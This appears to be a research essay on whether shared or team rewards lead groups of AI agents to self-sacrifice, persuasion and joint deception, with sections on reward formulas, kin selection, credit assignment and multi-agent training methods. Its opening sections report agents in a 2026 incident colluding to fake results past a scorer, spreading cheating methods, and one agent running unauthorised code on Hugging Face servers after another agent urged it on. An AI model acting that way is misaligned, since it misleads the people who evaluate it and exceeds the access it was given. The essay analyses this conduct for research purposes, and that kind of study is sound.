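# Self-sacrifice, persuasion and joint deception in groups of AI agents under shared reward

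## What would count as self-sacrifice, persuasion or deception by a group of AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line and acting on the results. Developers now run agents in large numbers. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started tens of thousands of them on a test of hacking skill and intended each one to work alone. Roughly 1,200 instead got onto an improvised message board, where the messages included requests for an agent to ruin its own chances so that the others could learn something.

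One of these agents, KAM1196A, had promised to try an experiment on its own test environment. If the experiment failed, KAM1196A would almost certainly fail its task too, and it tried to delay the experiment by two hours. Another agent, ARVO36861B, pressed it to keep the promise, arguing that KAM1196A had no score left to lose while the result "saves hundreds". In its reasoning, KAM1196A dwelt on the budget it would lose, then on the value of the result to everyone else, and ended with "We'll honor." Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the exchange in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, but they had pieced ARVO36861B's message together from separate parts and had not confirmed that KAM1196A went through with the experiment. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, joined them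 for six days on OpenAI's premises.

If KAM1196A did go through with it, it gave up its run for others after another agent pushed it to, and both were trying to fool the program they thought would judge their work. The question is whether groups of agents come to behave like this when they share a reward, or when they merely face the same judge. A quick answer could be wrong, because "sacrifice" and "persuasion" carry assumptions about people that may not hold for agents, and nobody was rewarding these agents as a team at the time.

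### Runs, scores and rewards

A run is one agent's single attempt at its task. It ends when the agent submits an answer, crashes or exhausts its budget. An automated program, the scorer, then decides whether the agent has passed. In a test, this result goes into a table, while in reinforcement learning it becomes a reward, a number that strengthens or weakens the model's tendency to repeat what it did. The reward doesn't show whether the agent succeeded honestly. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it into its answer and received a positive reward, which made the model more likely to do something similar again.

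Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents by reward while they act in the same environment. What each agent learns depends partly on what the others do and partly on whose results the developer counts towards its reward.

In a simple example, ten agents each have one broken program to repair, and each repaired program counts as 1. Under individual reward, an agent receives 1 if its own program works and 0 if it doesn't. The programs are independent, so an agent that works on another agent's program earns nothing for it and has less time for its own.

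Under shared reward, every agent receives the team's total. Suppose one agent abandons a program it would have repaired and instead helps three others finish theirs, which they could not have done without it. The team loses 1 point and gains 3, so the helper's own reward rises by 2, and training reinforces its behavior.

The agents face a common obstacle if the scorer again marks each one alone, but all ten programs fail because of the same faulty component. Whoever finds the fault can tell the other nine. If finding it uses up the finder's run, the other nine may pass while the finder gets 0. This is still individual reward, applied to tasks where one discovery would help everybody.

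The July agents worked on different tasks but faced a common obstacle. Many of the tasks appear to have had no legitimate solution, and an agent given one of these could pass only by getting a false result past the scorer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198.

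Facing a common obstacle is different from sharing a reward. Under a team reward, an agent that ruins its run to rescue three others raises its own reward, which largely explains the act. If the agents face a common obstacle but are scored separately, the agent gets nothing back, so something else has to explain the act. The agent may be following habits from earlier training, treating any message as an order, or acting on a belief that its run was already worthless. An experiment in which team-rewarded agents help one another is therefore no evidence that separately scored agents will. Plenty of cooperation under a common obstacle does benefit each agent, since two agents that swap hints can both come out ahead, so only acts with no return need a special explanation.

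A test does not normally change the model, so whatever inclined the July agents to help one another was either in place before the test began or came from what they read during it. OpenAI keeps agents apart in most of its training and testing but lets them delegate work and talk to one another in some of it, and it believes the unauthorised message boards grew out of habits learned in those sessions. Agents can learn to use a collaboration tool without learning from a team's reward, and it is disputed whether the July agents had ever learned from one.

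### Tests that look only at behaviour

**Self-sacrifice** is an act that lowers an agent's own expected score and raises that of others. A prompt from *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) describes a game in which a language model and its neighbours each pick GREEN or BROWN. Against a neighbour on GREEN, the model earns 7 for GREEN and 10 for BROWN; against a neighbour on BROWN, it earns nothing either way. With three neighbours on GREEN and one on BROWN, the model gives up 9 by choosing GREEN, because it earns 21 instead of 30. Its neighbours earn a total of 31 from playing with it, and would have earned nothing had it picked BROWN. Within that one round, choosing GREEN is self-sacrifice. Over many rounds it might not be, because the neighbours can return the favour and leave the model with more than it gave up.

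Real cases are harder to classify because an expected loss or benefit has to be expected by somebody. KAM1196A was "poisoned", the agents' word for an agent that had seen its answer by illegitimate means and so believed that the scorer would fail it. (Here "believed" means that the agent wrote this down and acted as though it were true.) It therefore expected to lose almost nothing by giving up its run. The belief was wrong because, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent had come by its answer, so a poisoned agent could have passed just by submitting. Wijk and colleagues also think it plausible that the plan behind this family of experiments could never have worked, in which case the hundreds of agents that the result was meant to save would have gained nothing from it. So KAM1196A expected to give up little and help others a lot, but it may have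 given up a lot and helped no one. Its expectations are evidence of what the model is disposed to do, while the actual effects determine whether the group was any better off.

Wijk and colleagues mostly use a more modest term, "self-risking experiment", for a test in which an agent risks failing its own task to give the group information. The term applies whether the agent has nearly everything or nearly nothing to lose, so it helps to ask how much the agent had to lose in each case.

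**Persuasion** requires a change in what another agent does, so a forceful message that nobody acts on is only an attempt. The best examples show the agent's behaviour before and after the message, as in a case OpenAI describes. An agent was about to run unauthorised code on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, but paused, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on. Venkatesh Rao, in an AI-assisted essay on the incident, observes that the agent had the same opportunity before and after the message but described the situation differently.

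Even here, nobody can be certain that the agent would not have joined without the message. Other agents read the same board, called the activity unethical and declined to join, so reading the board was not enough to make an agent join. The test also does not distinguish arguments from commands. Wijk and colleagues allow that agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions, in which case some of the apparent persuasion was obedience. Calling any of it cult-like would require further criteria.

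**Joint deception** requires at least two agents that contribute to a false impression in somebody or something else, which can be a program. For example, two agents jointly deceive a scorer if one works out how to falsify the record of a run and the other uses that method to get a pass. In July, agents did develop and share methods of this kind, though the successful uses that Wijk and colleagues found were small trials.

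Sharing answers, spreading an error and misleading others by accident are not joint deception in themselves, though they can look like it. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, an analysis of about 18,000 posts that agents left on an old German-language wiki, says that the agents "colluded", which it defines as cooperating to gain an advantage on the task in a way that the developers did not intend. Agents who share answers in this way are cheating by agreement, but they are deceiving only if they also make the result look like something it isn't. The agents who spread the false theory about the scorer across the July board were not deceiving anyone, because they were acting on the theory themselves. Some agents accidentally misled others by setting off a signal that the others were watching for, then posted an apology with a correction. Correcting a false impression as soon as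 one notices it is roughly the opposite of what a deceiver does, and observers can see that difference in the agents' behaviour without guessing at their intentions.

None of this requires feelings or a group mind. The agents themselves wrote of sacrifice and a "collective", and observers adopted the language. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, on "rational sacrifice" for the greater good, and David Rein of METR on a "complex mini-society of AIs". According to Rao, when an agent spends its remaining computation to benefit later agents, the act has the structure of a sacrifice. But the word also tends to imply loyalty, mortality and ambition, and no one has shown any of those.

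### What each kind of evidence can show

Only experiments that train agents together can show that the reward caused an effect. If researchers train one set of agents on individual reward and an otherwise identical set on shared reward, the difference in behaviour comes from the reward. But behaviour that earns reward in a training environment may not carry over to different tasks, larger models or interactions with strangers on a message board.

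Records from commercial training are closer to the systems people worry about, but they usually lack a comparison run with a different reward. OpenAI reviewed a training run that fed into the main July model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents, such as sharing data, rose sharply as training went on. This is consistent with training having rewarded such contact, but it doesn't show what would have happened under a different reward.

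A second group of studies places already trained models in constructed settings and describes the stakes in words. In the GREEN and BROWN game, for example, the prompt gives the payoffs and states that the neighbours are human. These studies are easy to repeat with one feature changed, so they are good at finding which feature of a situation produces a behaviour. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) counted how often agents did one another favours that bypassed the intended procedure. The rate was 86% with a channel that everyone could read and 20% without it, and agents stopped volunteering favours when the channel was removed. This is strong evidence about the channel but very little evidence about team rewards, because a model that only reads about a payoff has not learned from receiving one.

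Incidents are the only evidence that agents do these things when nobody has designed a scenario to elicit them. They are also the hardest evidence to reason from, because nobody controls the conditions and often nobody can rerun them. About 95% of the July agents that METR studied ran on an unreleased model that Wijk and colleagues call HPIM. OpenAI has closed off access to the model, and Wijk and colleagues could not query it. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The roughly 1,300 transcripts they read came mainly from a search for agents that had used the message board, so the sample over-represents cooperation and can't show how common it was among the tens of thousands of agents launched.

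Wijk and colleagues had so much material to read that they gave much of it to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and the researchers worry that it picked stories that make the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

People usually try to infer an agent's motive from its chain of thought, the text a model writes while it reasons. KAM1196A's "We'll honor", for example, comes from its chain of thought, not from a message it sent. This text is not a transcript of the computation inside the model, but it can affect what the model does next because the model reads it as it continues. Rao compares it to a mathematician's scratch paper and proposes a test: change the text, hold everything else as steady as possible, and see whether the agent's later actions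 change. If the agent would have acted the same way after writing "working on it", the original words made no difference to its actions. Rao also notes that text can steer an agent and still be false, as happened with the agents' theory of the scorer. Because outsiders don't have access to HPIM, they can't run this test on the agents that matter most here.

There is a decent argument for trusting at least some of this text, because the July agents wrote quite openly about faking records, which a model composing its reasoning to please a reader would presumably have left out. But their openness about cheating doesn't show that the flattering parts are trustworthy, and some of those parts are paraphrased. Wijk and colleagues could publish only thirty snippets of the original text and had to paraphrase others, including the lines in which agents call an act "altruistic". The phrase "Sacrifice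 rational" is verbatim, from a different agent that had a very large budget left. But just before it, the agent wrote that its own prospects were perhaps "already near zero", which makes it harder to call the agent selfless.

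## Why could a shared reward make an agent give up its own success?

A developer who trains agents as a team has to decide how much of each agent's reward should come from its own result and how much from everybody's. One option is to blend the two:

reward of agent i = (1 − t) × agent i's own result + t × the team's average result

Here t is a number between 0 and 1. At t = 0 each agent gets only its own reward, and at t = 1 every agent gets the team's average. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) used this formula for a team of five agents playing a video game, and called t "team spirit".

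### When giving up a run pays

Suppose five agents each have a 20% chance of passing their own task, and a pass counts as 1. If they all work alone, the team can expect one pass in total. Each agent's expected result and the expected team average are both 0.2, so the expected blended reward is 0.2 for any value of t.

Now one agent gives up its run to find something out, and what it finds raises the other four to 50%. The team can now expect 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 passes, an average of 0.4 per agent. The agent that gave up its run has a result of 0, so all it receives is its share of the average:

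(1 − t) × 0 + t × 0.4 = 0.4t

Failing its own task earns the agent more than 0.2 only if t is greater than 0.5. At t = 1, failing doubles its reward. At t = 0, failing leaves it with no reward, even if the other four become certain to pass. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) says that agents rewarded purely for their own contribution "have no reason to help other agents".

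The threshold depends a lot on what the agent had to lose. If its own chance of success was 5%, giving up the run is worthwhile once t exceeds about 0.18. If it had no chance, any t above 0 is enough. At t = 0 such an agent is indifferent, so a request from another agent might be enough to make it give up the run. A shared reward is therefore a much better explanation for an agent that gives up good prospects than for a "poisoned" one like KAM1196A, which thought it had almost no chance left.

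Even a pure team reward doesn't favour every sacrifice. Suppose the agent's experiment has only a one in ten chance of working. The other four agents' chance of passing then rises from 20% to 23%, and the expected number of passes is 0.92, compared with 1.0 if everyone worked alone. In this example, giving up the run raises the expected shared reward only if the experiment has more than a one in six chance of working.

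### How training could make it a habit

An agent can learn to give up its own success without doing this arithmetic. During training, the developer runs a model many times on similar tasks, and the runs differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. In a few runs, an agent may happen to drop its own task and test something for the others. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in runs that earned more reward than usual, and less likely to repeat what it did in runs that earned less.

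In the five-agent example, the usual reward is 0.2. The table shows how much higher or lower the agents' expected reward is when one of them gives up its run.

| t | The agent that gives up its run | Each agent it helps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 1 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

With separate scores, training teaches the model to use help but not to give it. With a fully shared reward, it strengthens both.

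This matters more when all the agents are copies of one model, as the five in Berner and colleagues' game were. Copies share the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. An update that makes one copy more likely to give up its run therefore does the same to every copy that is later in a similar position. Which copy gives up its run then depends on the circumstances, such as which one has the worst prospects or which one the others ask.

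The habit may survive in a test that scores agents separately because the model's weights contain tendencies to act in certain ways in certain situations, not the reward formula. If the test resembles the team training, with other agents around, a way to reach them and a task too hard for one agent, the model may do what earned reward in training, even though t has in effect fallen to 0. It may also run experiments for the group that have no chance of working, because similar experiments used to work.

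But the habit of self-sacrifice won't necessarily carry over to tasks where agents are scored separately. A model trained on a team reward might learn something like "help the other agents" or something like "do whatever raises my score". Both produce the same behavior while the score is shared, but a model that had learned the second would stop giving up its runs once it detected that results weren't pooled. The developer can also discourage the habit by including separately scored tasks where agents can communicate. Each sacrifice on those tasks lowers the agent's score by 0.2, so the model can learn to distinguish the two situations. Whether the habit carries over therefore depends on the mix of training tasks and how easily the model can identify which scoring rule applies.

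### How far the comparison with kin selection goes

Biologists faced a similar puzzle long before anyone trained a language model. Worker bees leave reproduction to their mother, and natural selection ought to eliminate a trait like that. The standard answer is Hamilton's rule, from 1964: a tendency to help spreads if

r × b > c

where c is what the helper loses in reproduction, b is what the recipient gains, and r is their genetic relatedness. *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory* (2013) describes r as a discount on replacing the helper's reproduction with the recipient's. An animal that gives up one offspring so that a full sibling (r = 0.5) can raise three more comes out ahead, because 0.5 × 3 is greater than 1.

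*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested the rule on simulated robots. Groups of eight robots pushed food items to a wall, and a robot that delivered an item could either keep the reward or split a reward among the other seven. The researchers varied c/b and the share of clones in each group, then bred the robots for 500 generations, with more successful robots more likely to pass on their genomes. Sharing evolved whenever r was greater than c/b and stayed rare whenever r was smaller. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports the same contrast in pairs, where robots paired with their own clones evolved to help often, while those paired with strangers helped less than they would have by chance.

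The blended reward leads to a condition of the same form. In a team of five at t = 0.5, an agent's own result has a weight of 0.6 in its reward (half directly, plus a fifth of the other half), and each teammate's result has a weight of 0.1. The ratio of these weights, 1/6, corresponds to r. In the worked example, the other four agents gain a total of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 passes, and 1.2 / 6 = 0.2 is exactly what the helper gives up, so t = 0.5 is the break-even point. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) goes in the opposite direction by giving artificial agents genes and adding the other agents' rewards to each agent's own in proportion to genetic similarity. It recovers Hamilton's rule as one of the conditions for cooperation.

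Under ordinary reinforcement learning, even identical copies of a model need a shared reward before training favors self-sacrifice. Perfect clones have r = 1, which would favor sacrifice whenever the group gains, but that result depends on what gets copied. When a simulated robot did well on food that a clone had given it, its whole genome became more likely to reach the next generation, including whatever in it had produced the sharing. When an agent passes thanks to another agent's help, training strengthens what the successful agent did, which was to use the help. The helper's own run still has a reward of 0. With no shared reward (t = 0), the quantity that plays the part of r is therefore 0, even though the two agents run on identical weights.

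Calling the copies related is also a problem, because relatedness in Hamilton's rule measures similarity relative to the population average, as Waibel and colleagues point out. Their groups of clones competed with groups that had other genomes. If every agent in training is the same model, a "family" of copies has no rival to displace, and the competition is between different behaviors of that one model.

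The losses also differ. An animal that dies for its siblings has no more offspring, whereas a model keeps its weights when one of its runs fails. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) deals with this by replacing reproduction with the rate at which agents complete tasks. That is sensible for designing a system, but it means the helper gives up only a score.

The comparison works better if developers select among whole models. A developer might test two versions of a model in teams, one whose copies work alone and pass 20% of the time, and another in which one copy in five gives up its run to help the rest. Each copy of the second version has a 1 in 5 chance of being the one that fails and a 4 in 5 chance of passing half the time, so it passes 40% of the time on average. A developer who kept the version with the higher average score would pick the self-sacrificing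 one without ever giving the agents a shared reward. This is much closer to what happened to the robots. However, the developer would see a difference only if the copies could help one another during the test.

### Free-riding

Free-riding, the opposite of giving up a run for the team, means benefiting from others' work without contributing. Sharing the reward more widely removes one reason to free-ride.

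Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, study situations in which the group does better whenever a member cooperates, but each member does better by not cooperating, as when users of a file-sharing network download without uploading. They ask how much of its own reward each agent can keep and still do better by cooperating. In a game where a player can either take 1 for itself or give 3 to the other player, both will cooperate if they keep less than three quarters of their own rewards and hand over the rest. With three players, where the other two split the gift of 3, each has to keep less than three fifths. By the same arithmetic, each of 100 players would have to keep less than 3%.

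Cooperation looks hopeless in large groups here because the gift stays at 3 however many players there are. A discovery is different because everyone can use it. If the agent in the worked example belonged to a team of 1,000 and its finding raised all 999 others from 20% to 50%, the value of t at which giving up its run becomes worthwhile would fall from 0.5 to about 0.4. A larger team therefore makes it slightly easier to justify an experiment that helps everyone, although it makes a favour to one teammate harder to justify.

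Sharing only part of the rewards can produce partial cooperation. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), players can contribute to a common good, and the first part of each contribution brings a higher return than the rest. Players who share no rewards do best by contributing nothing. If they share some of their rewards, they contribute until the return drops, and they contribute fully only if they share still more.

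At t = 1, an agent can't raise its expected reward by withholding work that would have helped the team, provided that it isn't penalized for doing the work. If the developer also deducts reward from each agent for the time it uses, free-riding can again raise an agent's reward. Suppose an agent in a team of five would certainly pass its task if it tried, but 0.3 would be deducted from its reward alone. Passing would add 1 to the team's total but only 0.2 to the average that each agent receives, so the agent gets more reward by staying idle.

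### Who earned the reward?

What agents learn depends not only on incentives but also on credit assignment, the problem of determining which behavior produced the reward. If four agents in a team work hard and the fifth does nothing, a pure team reward gives all five the same amount, and training strengthens the fifth agent's idleness along with the others' work. This should eventually correct itself, since teams with an idle member do worse on average, but the difference can take a great many runs to show.

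Larger teams need more training runs to detect the effect of one agent's pass. Suppose each agent again has an independent 20% chance of passing. In a team of five, luck among the other four typically moves the team's total by about 0.8 passes either way, so the effect of an agent's own pass is still fairly easy to detect. In a team of 1,000, luck among the other 999 typically moves the total by about 12.6, and training would need roughly 250 times as many runs to detect the effect as clearly. Berner and colleagues kept t low early in training for a similar reason, to give each agent a clearer signal about its own skills.

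Tumer and Wolpert's *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* reports the problem in simulations with 100 to 1,000 agents. Each agent controlled one faulty measuring device and decided whether to include it in a set, and the goal was for the errors in the set to cancel out. Agents whose reward was the team's result struggled to learn within the 200 steps allowed, and did worse than a simple search that kept any random change that helped.

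I think large teams can still learn self-sacrifice, even though noise in the shared reward hides the effect of an agent's ordinary work. If one agent in a team of 1,000 gives up its run and raises everyone else's chance of success from 20% to 50%, the expected number of successes rises from 200 to about 500, a change too large for luck to plausibly hide. Agents in a large group could therefore learn from a team reward to make rare discoveries for everybody, while learning very little about doing their own tasks well. But some agent has to stumble on such an act in training before any reward can strengthen it.

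### Paying an agent for what it added

A difference reward, the classic answer to credit assignment, is the team's reward minus what the team would have received had the agent not acted. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) gives this definition and traces the idea to work by Wolpert and Tumer in 1999. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls a version of it "wonderful life utility" because it compares the world with one in which the agent "had never existed".

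An idle agent now gets 0, because the team would have done just as well without it, so free-riding is no longer rewarded. But an agent that gives up its own run is still rewarded. The expected number of passes is 0.8 if the other four agents work alone and 2.0 if this agent sacrifices its run, so its difference reward is 1.2. If it had worked on its own task, the team's expected passes would have been 1.0 and its difference reward only 0.2. So a developer who switches from a pure team reward to difference rewards to stop free-riding does nothing to discourage self-sacrifice, and probably makes it easier to learn.

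A difference reward subtracts from the team's result an amount that doesn't depend on what the agent does, so any act that raises the team's result raises the agent's reward by the same amount. The subtraction removes noise, because the luck of agents that the act didn't affect can appear in both the team's result and the amount subtracted, and cancel. In the simulations with faulty devices, Tumer and Wolpert got the best results from a type of difference reward that compares an agent's action with its average action. It was the only reward with which the agents made good use of the extra devices as the groups grew.

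A difference reward is hard to compute because it depends on what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. In the wildfire benchmark, the simulator replays a single step without one agent's firefighting, under the same random conditions. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) notes that the method requires either the complete reward function or a simulator that the developer can reset, and that someone has to choose what the agent would have done "by default". For language-model agents that spend hours on a task, rerunning the whole team without each member in turn would take a lot of computation. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) tries to limit this computation by removing one agent at a time and making only a few comparisons per prompt.

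Removing an agent to calculate its difference reward can also distort the comparison. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several agents each cover a region and another combines their output into a report. When the researchers removed one agent's output, the combining agent had to work from an unfamiliar, incomplete input, so the result partly measured how well it handled the missing output. A plain shared reward worked well enough that they concluded they didn't need difference rewards, so the difficulty of assigning credit evidently doesn't stop every small team from learning.

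Agents can fail to learn to help each other even in very simple tasks. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2025) put two agents in a small grid with one key and two locked doors. Each agent earns a small reward for opening its own door, and both earn a larger one if both doors open, so the first agent has to drop the key after using it. It loses nothing by dropping the key at that point, so the task tests learning to help rather than self-sacrifice. But neither agent can see that the other has dropped the key for it. With every method Malenfant and Richards first tried, agents opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. These methods included COMA, a well-known method that estimates something close to a difference reward.

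Once the agents had a record of their own last action, those trained with a simple method did much better than chance, but those trained with methods designed for teams still failed. A language-model agent can normally read its earlier actions as text, and on a message board it can also read who helped whom. It may therefore learn this kind of help more easily than the agents in the grid did, though the grid experiment alone can't show this.

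## How do agents behave when a team is rewarded together or given one goal?

Researchers rewarded agents as a team years before they could do so with language models. The best-known example is OpenAI Five, which learned to play the video game Dota 2. In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base, and each player controls one character, called a hero. OpenAI used five copies of one neural network as the players and trained the network by having it play against itself. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions.

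### OpenAI Five and hide-and-seek

OpenAI (2018) raised team spirit, the weight on the team's average reward in each bot's own reward, from 0 to 1 during training. While the weight was low, the bots stole kills from one another. As it rose, they started saving one another and fighting as a group, according to Brooke Chan, one of the developers. The bots could not send one another messages, so they coordinated by reacting to what they saw in the game. Blitz, a professional commentator who had played against them, said the team felt like "five selfless players that know a good general strategy".

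How selfless they were depends on what a hero had to lose. Berner and colleagues report that a hero lost 1 for dying, a penalty OpenAI assigned to that hero alone. Every hero on the team received 5 for winning the game and 2.25 when an enemy's outermost tower fell. So even with team spirit at 0, a hero gained if its death brought down a tower that would otherwise have stood. Saving teammates was less rewarding. Counting only the penalties for dying, a hero that died to save two others gained only once team spirit passed about 0.83, and a hero that died to save one could at best break even.

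The most direct evidence that a hero did something like this is an anecdote from the 2019 match, where OpenAI let people play on the same side as its bots. The commentator Sheever said afterwards that "my Viper gave his life for me". The bot may have died in order to save her, which would meet the test of self-sacrifice, or it may have misjudged a fight, and one player's impression can't tell the two apart. OpenAI had trained the bots only with copies of themselves as teammates, but whatever they had learned about helping seems to have carried over, at least partly, to playing with people.

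OpenAI also describes the team repeatedly sacrificing its own "safe lane", a part of the map that is easy for it to defend, to take control of the opponents' safe lane. The team gives up territory in this trade, but no single hero has to do worse for the others. "Support" heroes also sacrificed less than they usually do in human teams, which give them low priority for gold and experience. OpenAI Five gave them plenty of both early in the game.

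Berner and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the bots shared a single reward, based only on whether the team won or lost. Without bonuses for particular acts, the bots learned much more slowly, but they still learned to beat a simple scripted opponent consistently. They coordinated their fights late in the game, though they seemed to play the early game less well. A pure team reward can therefore be enough to produce teamwork.

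OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents had a simpler reward. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. Every hider received +1 when all of them were hidden and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. Competition between the teams produced six successive phases of strategy. For example, the hiders learned to build shelters from several boxes, which led the seekers to learn to use ramps to get over obstacles.

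Many of these strategies required coordination, but the hiders had no reason to sacrifice themselves for one another, even though they shared their reward completely. If one hider showed itself to draw the seekers away, the whole team received −1, just as if the seekers had spotted everyone.

### Who gets the reward when a language model leads a team?

In a team of language models, a lead agent often splits up the task, helpers each do a part and report back, and the lead agent writes the final answer. The developer can check that answer, but has to decide whether and how much to reward the helpers for it. Among published methods, WideSeek-R1 rewards helpers for the lead agent's outcome, M-GRPO does so only in part, and PARL, from the Chinese company Moonshot, doesn't. Commentators on the July incident have said much the same, but without the qualification about M-GRPO.

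In *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced M-GRPO and trained a lead agent and a helper as two separate models to answer questions by searching the web. The lead agent could call the helper several times during one question, and its reward was almost entirely for a correct final answer. The helper's reward had three parts: 0.1 for a correctly formatted report, 0.4 if the lead agent's final answer was right, and up to 0.5 based on another language model's grade of its work on the subtask. Hong and colleagues call the balance between the last two crucial. If the final answer counted for more, a helper that did good work would too often lose reward because of somebody else's mistake. But the helper could learn to get good grades for work that didn't help anyone if the grade had more weight.

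Under these weights, the kind of sacrifice that increased reward in the five-agent example would reduce the helper's reward. If the grade runs from 0 to 1, a helper that abandons a subtask it would have done perfectly loses 0.5 and gains only 0.4, even if this turns the lead agent's certain failure into certain success. The helper can still gain by doing its own part slightly less well to help the team, but only if the lead agent's chance of success rises by more than 1.25 times the drop in the helper's grade.

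*WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives every agent in a team the same reward. One small model with 4 billion parameters acts as both the lead agent and its helpers, and the lead can start up to ten helpers at a time for up to ten rounds. During training, the researchers run several teams on the same question and score each team's final answer. Each agent's reward is its team's score minus the average across teams, divided by the standard deviation. If four teams score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, every agent in the best team gets about +1.4 and every agent in the worst gets about −1.4, regardless of the quality of its own work.

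Under PARL, the method in the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot trained only the lead agent and froze the helpers' weights, so the helpers learn nothing from the team's result. The lead agent treats their output much as it would treat a web search result. Moonshot froze the helpers to avoid the credit assignment problem. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) uses the same arrangement in its main experiments, with a trained supervisor and frozen helpers.

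The difference is clearest when a helper's work and the team's answer come apart:

| Method | Helper does its part perfectly, but the team's answer is wrong | Helper does its part badly, but the team's answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| M-GRPO | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| WideSeek-R1 | Low, like the rest of the team | High, like the rest of the team |
| PARL | No training | No training |

WideSeek-R1 comes closest to the pure team reward of the theory. But its helpers, unlike the agents in the five-agent example, have no tasks of their own to pass or fail. A helper that uses its whole budget checking something for the lead agent loses nothing, because it isn't scored separately. Training of this kind could well teach a model to be useful to whoever gives it work, but whether it would also teach the model to give up a score of its own is a separate question.

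OpenAI's practice is harder to check. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, calls Kimi K2.5 the most openly documented industrial case. The survey's account of Codex, OpenAI's coding product that can run several agents in parallel, relies on product material and doesn't claim that OpenAI has published a training objective for teams.

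### Division of labour and wasted helpers

Xu and colleagues give the most useful numbers on whether such training makes a team better. Their main test has 200 tasks in which the agents search for facts about many things and arrange them in a table. The score, item F1, combines the share of cells in the agents' table that are right with the share of all correct cells that the agents found. For comparison, the researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter model to work alone, with the same data and tools.

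| | Working alone | Lead agent with helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 20.1% | 31.2% |
| After this training | 28.1% | 40.0% |

Dividing the work added 11 or 12 points whether or not the researchers had trained the model. Training added 8.0 points to the single agent and 8.8 to the team, so most of the team's gain from training also appears when a single agent is trained on its own reward. By this measure, the synergy that Xu and colleagues argue joint training creates between the lead agent and its helpers is small. It is easier to see in large teams. With ten helpers, the untrained model's score started to fall, probably because their conflicting reports overwhelmed the lead agent, while the trained model's score was still rising. Even then, the trained model got the whole table right only 0.4% of the time.

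The benefit also depends on whether there is much work to divide. On ordinary single-answer questions, the trained team averaged 59.0% and the trained single agent 57.0%.

Hong and colleagues compared three arrangements on harder questions: a trained lead agent with a trained helper, a trained lead agent with a frozen helper, and a single trained agent. In training, the team with the trained helper did best and the single agent did worst. The team with the trained helper also beat the one with the frozen helper on all three public tests. This is decent evidence for training the helpers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the shared part of their reward. Hong and colleagues didn't test a helper rewarded only for its own subtask, which might have improved just as much.

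Under a fully shared reward, the waste that Xu and colleagues single out came from the lead agent, which kept starting more helpers without improving the answer. If every helper counts equally in training, a successful team with twenty helpers has far more influence than one with two, so the model can learn to start helpers even when they aren't useful. Xu and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging over the agents in each team, which gives both teams the same influence. Helpers might also free-ride when the reward is fully shared. Xu and colleagues accept that their reward doesn't show whether the lead agent gave bad instructions or a helper carried out good ones badly, and that this may keep the team from correcting particular mistakes.

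The Kimi Team found that, without a reward for delegating, the lead agent tended to do everything itself, which they call "serial collapse". They gave it a small reward for starting helpers. But a lead agent can collect that reward by starting many helpers with nothing sensible to do, so they added another reward for subtasks that the helpers finished. They gradually reduced both extra rewards to zero during training, which left only the reward for the final result.

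They also limited the time a team could take, measured by the steps of the slowest helper in each round. If three helpers need 10, 10 and 40 steps, the round counts as 40, and adding a fourth that needs 5 leaves it at 40. Splitting the first three helpers' 60 steps evenly lowers the count to 20. The lead agent therefore has a reason to divide work well, but not to start helpers that don't shorten the longest job. On broad searches, the resulting system scored 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times faster.

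Running many helpers at once doesn't guarantee that a team finishes much sooner. *SwarmBench* (2026) tests how well models direct a group of helpers. Kimi K2.5 ran the most at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. To save time, the lead agent has to keep its helpers from waiting unnecessarily and repeating work. PARL's reward for starting helpers may not be why Kimi K2.5 ran so many, since a Qwen model from a different developer also ran far more at once than most.

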